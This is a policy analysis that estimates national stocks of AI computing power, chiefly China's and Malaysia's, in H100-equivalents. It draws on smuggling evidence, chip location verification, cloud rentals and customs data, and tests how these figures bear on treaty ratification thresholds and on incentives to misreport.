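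Networking equipment can also help estimate the number of chips. An inventory for the Shanghai site lists more than 10,000 Nvidia ConnectX-7 cards, which connect servers. A common design uses one card per GPU, so the site could have had around 10,000 GPUs, compared with 4,096 if all 512 leased servers were there and had eight each. Some of the cards may have been spares or parts of storage machines, but the loan records could also omit servers that their owner bought outright.

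The New York Times learned more from the same kind of filing by checking serial numbers against records on the websites of Supermicro and Gigabyte. It identified nearly 400 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at companies in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui, according to The Straits Times' *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026). Most had H100s or H200s, and 28 had Blackwells. Many of the filings predated the December 2025 decision to allow H200 sales to China. Supermicro said it did not do business with the companies, which is compatible with the finding because servers often pass through several dealers.

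If each of the 400 servers has eight chips, together they contain about 3,500 H100e, roughly 0.5% of Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling into China through 2025. Adding them to the 764 would risk counting some machines twice, because both investigations used central-bank filings and both include Wuhu Century Longteng, the company that pledged the 252 modules. Both also omit machines that nobody used to secure a loan or lease.

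#### Chips that report over the internet

Loan records can show that a company has a server, but the server may be switched off. Monitoring software is better evidence of operation, because it reports from running machines. Liu reports in *Nvidia's Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network* that the Israeli security firm Lava examined more than 12,000 GPUs and found 32 B300s reporting through monitoring systems linked to the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company. American rules bar sales of the B300 to China.

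The chip model is probably right, since the software reads it from the hardware, but the location is less certain. Crawford quotes Lava's warning that a proxy or private network could relay traffic from elsewhere through a Chinese address. Thirty-two chips would fill only four eight-GPU servers. Lava also could not have found machines whose operators had secured their monitoring systems, as a smuggler would have good reason to do, so the count of 32 cannot be used to estimate how many B300s are in China.

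### Location verification

Data-centre evidence would be much easier to collect if chips could provide verifiable location data. Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) assessed ways to do this in a 2026 report. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviews Feldgoise about the report.

One assessment compared physical, mail-in and video inspections, as well as inventory software and geolocation, on whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. It found that only two methods currently meet all four criteria: physical inspections and ping-based location verification, in which a trusted server sends a signal to the chip and times the reply.

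A ping's timing limits how far away a chip can be, because no signal can travel faster than light. In optical fibre a signal covers about 200,000 kilometres per second, so each millisecond of the round trip allows at most 100 kilometres of distance. If a chip answers a trusted server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is less than 500 kilometres away by cable and cannot be in mainland China. A slow reply does not prove that a chip has moved to China, because it may come from a nearby chip on a congested network.

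#### Costs

CSET compared the cost of physical inspections and pings in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar in any of them. An earlier study, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, also found that timing-based software would be fairly cheap. It estimated in 2024 that a scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

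Those comparisons are about catching smugglers. Feldgoise says pings would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter. He also says ping-based verification has serious limitations, and CSET recommends supplementing it with physical inspections, especially to follow up leads.

#### Limits for counting a national stock

A chip that is switched off cannot respond to a ping. None of the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would respond, and a regulator could not distinguish them from chips that had broken or had been smuggled elsewhere and disconnected. Pings therefore measure something close to the installed stock, and someone has to visit the warehouse to check the chips in storage.

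Pings also cannot distinguish between places that are close together. Shenzhen is just across the boundary from Hong Kong, and moving a chip between them might change the signal's travel time by less than a millisecond, which ordinary network delays could easily hide. The method would work much better for telling whether a chip is in Malaysia or China than for detecting chips that leave the Hong Kong stockpile.

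A third limit is security. Each chip needs a secret key to prove that it, and not another machine, is answering. Someone who extracted the key could put it in a computer near the trusted server, have that computer answer in the chip's place, and send the chip anywhere.

Coverage is also a practical problem. Nvidia's existing Fleet Intelligence tool lets customers verify what chips they have and where. It uses data from the servers and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use the tool. The records support audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*.

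Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 GPUs, fewer than Megaspeed alone imported and about 0.5% of the leading chips that *How to Catch a GPU* counts worldwide. The new requirement will raise that number, but it does not apply to American companies, which own most of the world's AI computing power. Even if every neocloud abroad complied, the tool would give a partial count for countries such as Malaysia and very little information about the United States.

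The proposed Chip Security Act could extend coverage by requiring location tracking of exported GPUs, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, but BIS has very few staff and little money for enforcement. If 1% of a million tracked chips went offline for maintenance on a given day, 10,000 chips would stop reporting their location, and the agency would need a way to distinguish them from smuggled ones.

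### Chips in one country and users in another

Knowing a chip's exact location does not show who benefits from its use. Tech Policy Press's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, whose location data would look the same whether it was running regional services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

A chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents counts toward Malaysia's stock by location and China's capacity by use, so the two measures need separate totals. Megaspeed seems to have bought 249 Nvidia racks, with about 45,000 H100e, for a subsidiary of Alibaba. An analyst can count these in Malaysia's stock or in China's capacity, but adding the two would count the racks twice. ChinaTalk's estimate of the computing power that Chinese companies use abroad is about 5% of its world total of 20 million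 H100e. If a treaty counted that computing power in both China's share and the host countries' shares, national shares would add up to about 105%.

Use is also harder to measure than location because it can change without any hardware moving. A cloud company can give a cluster to a Chinese customer in the morning and to a Japanese one in the afternoon. A sensible measure would average over time:

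**capacity used = H100e-hours supplied ÷ hours in the period**

A quarter has about 2,190 hours, so a Chinese company that buys 21.9 million H100e-hours in a quarter has bought the equivalent of 10,000 H100s running continuously. Cloud companies have the records for this calculation because they bill customers for their usage. If a customer reserves a cluster and leaves half of it idle, the contract shows twice as much capacity as the customer used, so an analyst also has to choose whether to count reserved or used capacity.

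Rules on remote access could change these figures quickly. If BIS refused all the licences that existing data centres need under the November 2026 rule, China's capacity by use could fall sharply while the national stocks of China and Malaysia stayed the same.

Nvidia had begun imposing its own limits before that rule. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reports a 51% non-Chinese quota for Nvidia's partners, which would still let Chinese customers use up to 49% of a partner's capacity. Industry estimates already put the Chinese market's share of Malaysian data-centre capacity at about half, so the quota might barely change Chinese use in Malaysia overall if every operator had a similar mix of customers. But a company like Megaspeed, whose known contracts are mainly with Chinese customers, might have to find new users for much of its hardware.

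## Putting the records together: how precise a national figure can be

China at the end of 2025 is a good example for combining all these records into one national estimate, because analysts have studied its stock more closely than any other country's and the H200s now in Hong Kong had not yet arrived. The estimate covers chips on Chinese soil, so it leaves out machines Chinese companies rent abroad.

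### China at the end of 2025

Chinese companies owned about 1.16 million H100e at that date, excluding smuggled chips. This Epoch AI figure comes from a New York Times article quoted in Chip Briefing's newsletter, *Weekly*. It is consistent with the roughly 1.2 million implied by Epoch's smuggling report. Epoch AI thinks most chips that Chinese companies own are in China, so the ownership figure is a fair substitute for a count of chips located there.

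Epoch usually rounds the world total to 20 million H100e. Cuofano (2026), in a business newsletter, gives 21.3 million, which fits Epoch's other statements slightly better. On that total, China's 1.16 million is 5.4%, and Epoch AI describes the share without smuggling as "just over 5%". Adding the bottom, middle and top of Epoch's smuggling estimate gives:

| Smuggled chips (H100e) | Total in China (H100e) | Share of 21.3 million |
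|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 1.45 million | 6.8% |
| 660,000 | 1.82 million | 8.5% |
| 1.6 million | 2.76 million | 13.0% |

The world total is the same in every row because smuggling only moves chips between countries. Nvidia booked the revenue for a smuggled chip when it sold the chip to a server maker or a small cloud company, so Epoch's total already includes that chip. An analyst who added the 1.6 million to the world total as well would put China's share at 12%.

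Smuggled chips also have to be subtracted from some other country's estimate. Epoch AI assumes that they came from smaller buyers, mostly in Asia, rather than from the largest American buyers. If the United States has 72% of the world's computing power, sales records seem to leave about 4.8 million H100e for all countries other than the United States and China. If smuggling was at the top of the estimated range, a third of that is actually in China.

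Epoch's figure of 1.16 million leaves out China's smaller chipmakers. ChinaTalk counts nine of them, with a total of about 204,000 H100e. The largest are Alibaba's T-Head, with 70,500, and Cambricon, with 44,000. Including all nine raises the three shares to 7.7%, 9.4% and 13.8%.

Legal purchases and domestic production are uncertain too. ChinaTalk's 90% ranges are 395,000 to 570,000 H100e for purchases and 560,000 to 1.1 million for production. If the errors in these two figures and in Epoch's smuggling estimate are unrelated, China had about 2 million H100e, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 3 million. That is about 9% of the world total, probably between 7% and 14%.

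Nearly all of the uncertainty at the top of the range comes from smuggling. Perfect records of legal sales and Chinese production would raise the bottom from 1.5 million to about 1.65 million but would hardly change the top.

### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

A country's share can be more reliable than the counts behind it. Epoch AI says most of its sales estimates have 90% ranges that span a factor of about two. If Epoch has assumed too low a price for Nvidia's chips everywhere, it has overcounted every owner's chips by the same proportion, so each owner's share of Nvidia's chips is still right. China's share of all AI chips would change somewhat, because the Huawei figures come from other analysts.

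Some errors cancel only by luck. Leaving out the smaller Chinese chipmakers lowers the estimate of China's share by almost a percentage point. Ignoring broken chips could raise it by nearly as much, if China's chips are about a year older than average. Correcting only one of these errors would probably make the estimate less accurate.

Adding up ranges can also make a total look more uncertain than it is. ChinaTalk gives a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e for all the computing power China can use, including rented machines abroad. Those limits are almost exactly the sums of the low ends and the high ends of its four component estimates. The true total would be at either extreme only if all four estimates were badly wrong in the same direction. If their errors are unrelated, the range should be more like 2.2 to 4 million.

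The world total has to use the same definition as the national one. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100e were running worldwide at the end of 2025, assuming installation takes one quarter. Dividing China's 1.82 million delivered H100e by that figure gives 11%, well above the 8.5% obtained when the world total also counts deliveries.

Epoch's totals also leave out Nvidia's own inventory, which was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025. Finished chips in that inventory belong in the national stock of the country where they were held. The omission probably matters little for China but could matter a lot for Taiwan.

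### Working backwards from what Chinese AI needs

ChinaTalk also published an estimate that does not use chip sales at all. In ChinaTalk's companion article, Nick Corvino works out how much computing power China's AI services and training runs need:

1. **Serving users.** Running models for users takes about 237,000 H100e working continuously. The largest part, about 50,000, is for businesses that build AI into their own software. Corvino puts this at 40% of the American level.
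2. **Idle time.** He assumes that the chips serving users are busy 55% of the time, so China needs 431,000 of them.
3. **Training.** He estimates 298 million H100e-hours a year. If training clusters run for four months a year at 80% utilisation, that takes 128,000 H100e.
4. **The whole fleet.** The total is about 558,000. He divides it by 20%, his guess at the share of China's chips that are doing anything at a given moment, and gets 2.8 million.

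This nearly matches ChinaTalk's supply-side total, and the two analysts compared results only after finishing. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* later described the two estimates as converging on 2.5 to 2.8 million.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the total depends largely on the 20% figure. Corvino points out that the total would be 5.6 million at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%.

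The last step also seems to count idle time twice, because the 558,000 already includes chips that sit idle between requests and between training runs. If 20% is the share of chips working at a given moment, the number working at that moment is what should be divided by 20%. Spread over a year, 298 million H100e-hours equals about 34,000 chips running nonstop, so the number working is about 271,000. Dividing that by 20% gives 1.4 million, half the published result and below even the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counts inside China.

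A reader's comment on the ChinaTalk article offers evidence in the opposite direction, citing a Chinese government claim that the country's models process 140 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day. At Corvino's rate of 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour, that would take 7.3 million H100e, about a third of the world's computing power. The rate is probably far too low for such a total, since token counts often include the text that users send, and chips read text much faster than they write it. But if the rate could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, token demand is weak evidence of whether China has 1.5 million H100e or 3 million.

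Even a perfect estimate of demand for computing power would not establish the size of the national stock, because a Chinese chatbot needs the same amount whether its chips are in Shanghai or Johor.

### Which estimates are independent

Several estimates put China's stock close to 2 million H100e, but some of them reuse the same figures. ChinaTalk's figures for legal purchases and Huawei chips add up to 1.163 million H100e, matching Epoch's 1.16 million, because ChinaTalk took nearly all of them from Epoch. In ChinaTalk's domestic count, only the figure for smaller chipmakers is new.

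The smuggling figures overlap in a similar way, because ChinaTalk and Epoch both built on CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*. In October 2026 Tavenner cited "one estimate" of over 450,000 smuggled chips. That could be Epoch's 466,000 chips or ChinaTalk's 452,000 H100e, but either way it is not further evidence.

Two other figures are more independent. The brokerage Bernstein put China's AI computing power in 2025 at around 14% of the American level, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Chip Briefing quotes. That would give China about 10% of the world total if the United States has 72% to 75%.

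The other comes from the Chinese government. A reader's comment on ChinaTalk's supply count cites an official speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. If that means 16-bit operations, as such Chinese totals usually do, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, or 7.5% of the world total. If it means 8-bit operations, it equals 800,000 H100s, which is less than Epoch's count even without smuggled chips. It is unclear whether officials included smuggled chips, or small cards that Epoch ignores.

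| Estimate | Result for China | What it starts from | What it shares with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, company records plus smuggling | 1.8 million H100e | Revenue, analysts' reports, smuggling cases | Analysts' Huawei figures, CNAS's dealer figures |
| ChinaTalk, supply side, chips in China only | 1.8 million H100e | Chip counts | Almost everything except the smaller chipmakers |
| Epoch AI, customs records | About 10% of the world total | Trade data from many countries | Domestic production |
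| ChinaTalk, demand side | 2.8 million H100e, including rented machines | Users, tokens and training runs | Very little |
| Bernstein | 14% of the American level | Its own research | Probably some industry sources |
| Chinese government speech | Perhaps 1.6 million H100e | Official statistics | Unknown |

The customs-based estimate is the most useful check on the others, at least for imported chips, and it agrees with them on the number of chips. ChinaTalk estimates 1.97 million legally purchased chips and 1.25 million Huawei chips. With Epoch's 466,000 smuggled chips, that makes about 3.7 million, or 18% of the 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide. 何 reports the same 18% from the customs data. The dates differ by about six months and the Huawei figures share sources, so an exact match is partly luck. Still, the match would be hard to explain if legal imports had been half or double what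 the sales records imply.

None of these sources gives a world total independent of Epoch's, and Cuofano's 21.3 million appears to come from Epoch's data too. The best evidence for Epoch's total is still the packaging and memory check, along with the sales figures that Nvidia's chief executive gave in 2025.

### Testing treaty thresholds

Whether a range of 7% to 14% is precise enough depends on the threshold. With a 50% threshold, US ratification would be both necessary and sufficient, and no plausible correction to the Chinese figure would change that. Estimates of the American share run from 72%, Epoch AI's customs-based figure, to about 75% for the end of 2025, an earlier Epoch figure that 何 reports.

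With a 90% threshold, China has a veto only if its share is above 10%. The table applies the same test to four thresholds, using the shares without the smaller chipmakers:

| Threshold | China has 6.8% | China has 8.5% | China has 13% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| 90% | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
| 92% | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| 95% | Needed | Needed | Needed |

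A 90% threshold is therefore a bad choice for anyone who wants to know in advance whether China has a veto. If Epoch's smuggling estimate is lognormal, as such skewed distributions usually are, there is about a one in four chance that China's share was above 10%. Including the smaller chipmakers raises the chance to more than one in three. The customs-based figure of "about 10%" doesn't settle the question, because the unrounded figure could be above or below 10%.

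Reaching 95% of the total requires including China throughout the range of estimates, and would even if there had been no smuggling. The main threat to that conclusion is the US Commerce Department's low figure for Huawei's production in 2025. If that figure is right and smuggling was at the bottom of its range, China's share falls to about 5%. Counting the smaller chipmakers raises it to about 6%.

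But such a high threshold gives a veto to any group of countries with more than 5% of the world's computing power. Countries other than the United States and China have about a fifth of it, so a quarter of that share would be enough to block the treaty. Negotiators who want both big powers in could instead name them as countries that must ratify. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty does this with a list of 44 countries. Several have not ratified, so the treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, is still not in force.

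The counting date matters as much as the threshold, and a government that expected its share to fall would want an early one. The same Epoch figures give Chinese companies roughly 244,000 H100e at the beginning of 2024, and Cuofano puts the world total in that quarter at about 2.5 million. China's share was therefore about 10% even without smuggled chips, nearly twice the comparable share two years later.

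### The same exercise for a small hub

Estimates are much less precise for a small hub such as Malaysia. Taiwan shipped about $11.3 billion of computer equipment there in the 16 months to April 2025. If all of it was eight-GPU H100 servers at $300,000 each, Malaysia received about 300,000 H100e.

At the same price, the servers that Juniewicz found missing from Malaysia's export records come to about 85,000 H100e. The periods do not match exactly, but the effect is clear enough. Malaysia's stock was 300,000 H100e if none of those servers came out of it and 215,000 if all of them did. The higher figure is 40% above the lower. The same servers are only about 5% of China's total.

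Megaspeed's missing chips alone could make as much difference as the whole trade gap. Epoch AI puts them at about 111,000 H100e, over a third of the 300,000. A decision by Beijing could have a larger effect in Hong Kong. If Beijing admitted the roughly 600,000 H200s stored there and nobody recorded their departure, most of Hong Kong's estimated stock would probably be chips that had already left.

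A hub with about 1% of the world's computing power will rarely decide whether a treaty enters into force. The error would matter more if the treaty imposed duties on every country above a fixed share. Malaysia's two figures for the end of 2025 are 1.0% and 1.4% of the world total, so if the cutoff were 1.2%, its duties would depend on how officials interpreted one gap in the trade data.

### Reasons to report too little or too much

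Apart from smuggling, the errors so far have mostly been honest mistakes. Once a treaty attached consequences to the figures, governments and companies would have reasons to change them.

Corvino believes that Chinese AI developers already understate how much computing power they use, because a low figure makes them look efficient and attracts less attention from export-control officials. He therefore takes the amount that the Chinese company DeepSeek disclosed for training its V3 model and multiplies it by 1.5. The multiplier is a guess, and he also uses it in his estimates for other developers.

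Exaggeration is also common. ChinaTalk has described "fake" and "pseudo" clusters of 10,000 GPUs in China, and a government response to them. A local government that wants investment, or an operator that wants subsidies, gains from announcing a large cluster even if the chips do not work together or do not exist. An official total based on such announcements would overstate the stock, while one based on developers' disclosures would understate it.

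With a 90% threshold, a Chinese government that wanted a veto would have a reason to report more chips than it had. If its true share was 9.4%, it would need to report about 140,000 extra H100e to reach 10%. That is around 180,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, less than a third of the number Epoch thinks Huawei made in 2025. Other countries' customs records couldn't disprove the claim, because chips made and used in China never cross a border.

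If the treaty instead set limits or membership fees according to each country's stock, the same government would want to report fewer accelerators. Using one declared figure for both purposes would help, because a country that exaggerated to get a veto would also pay more or face tighter limits. But a government that cared far more about the veto than the fees might still exaggerate.

Nuclear inspectors rely on trade data much less than analysts of AI chips do. A country declares its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and inspectors check the accounts against what they measure on site. They add receipts to the opening stock and subtract removals, much as analysts do for chips. When a sender and a receiver record different amounts for one shipment, the agency calls this a shipper/receiver difference and looks for the reason. Inspectors may also question a declaration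 or ask for a visit because of export records and other trade information, but the agency would not calculate a country's plutonium from them. If inspectors treated AI chips the same way, they would respond to the Malaysian gap by questioning both customs services and visiting the companies that imported the servers. They would not add 85,000 H100e to China's total until they knew what the servers contained and where they were.
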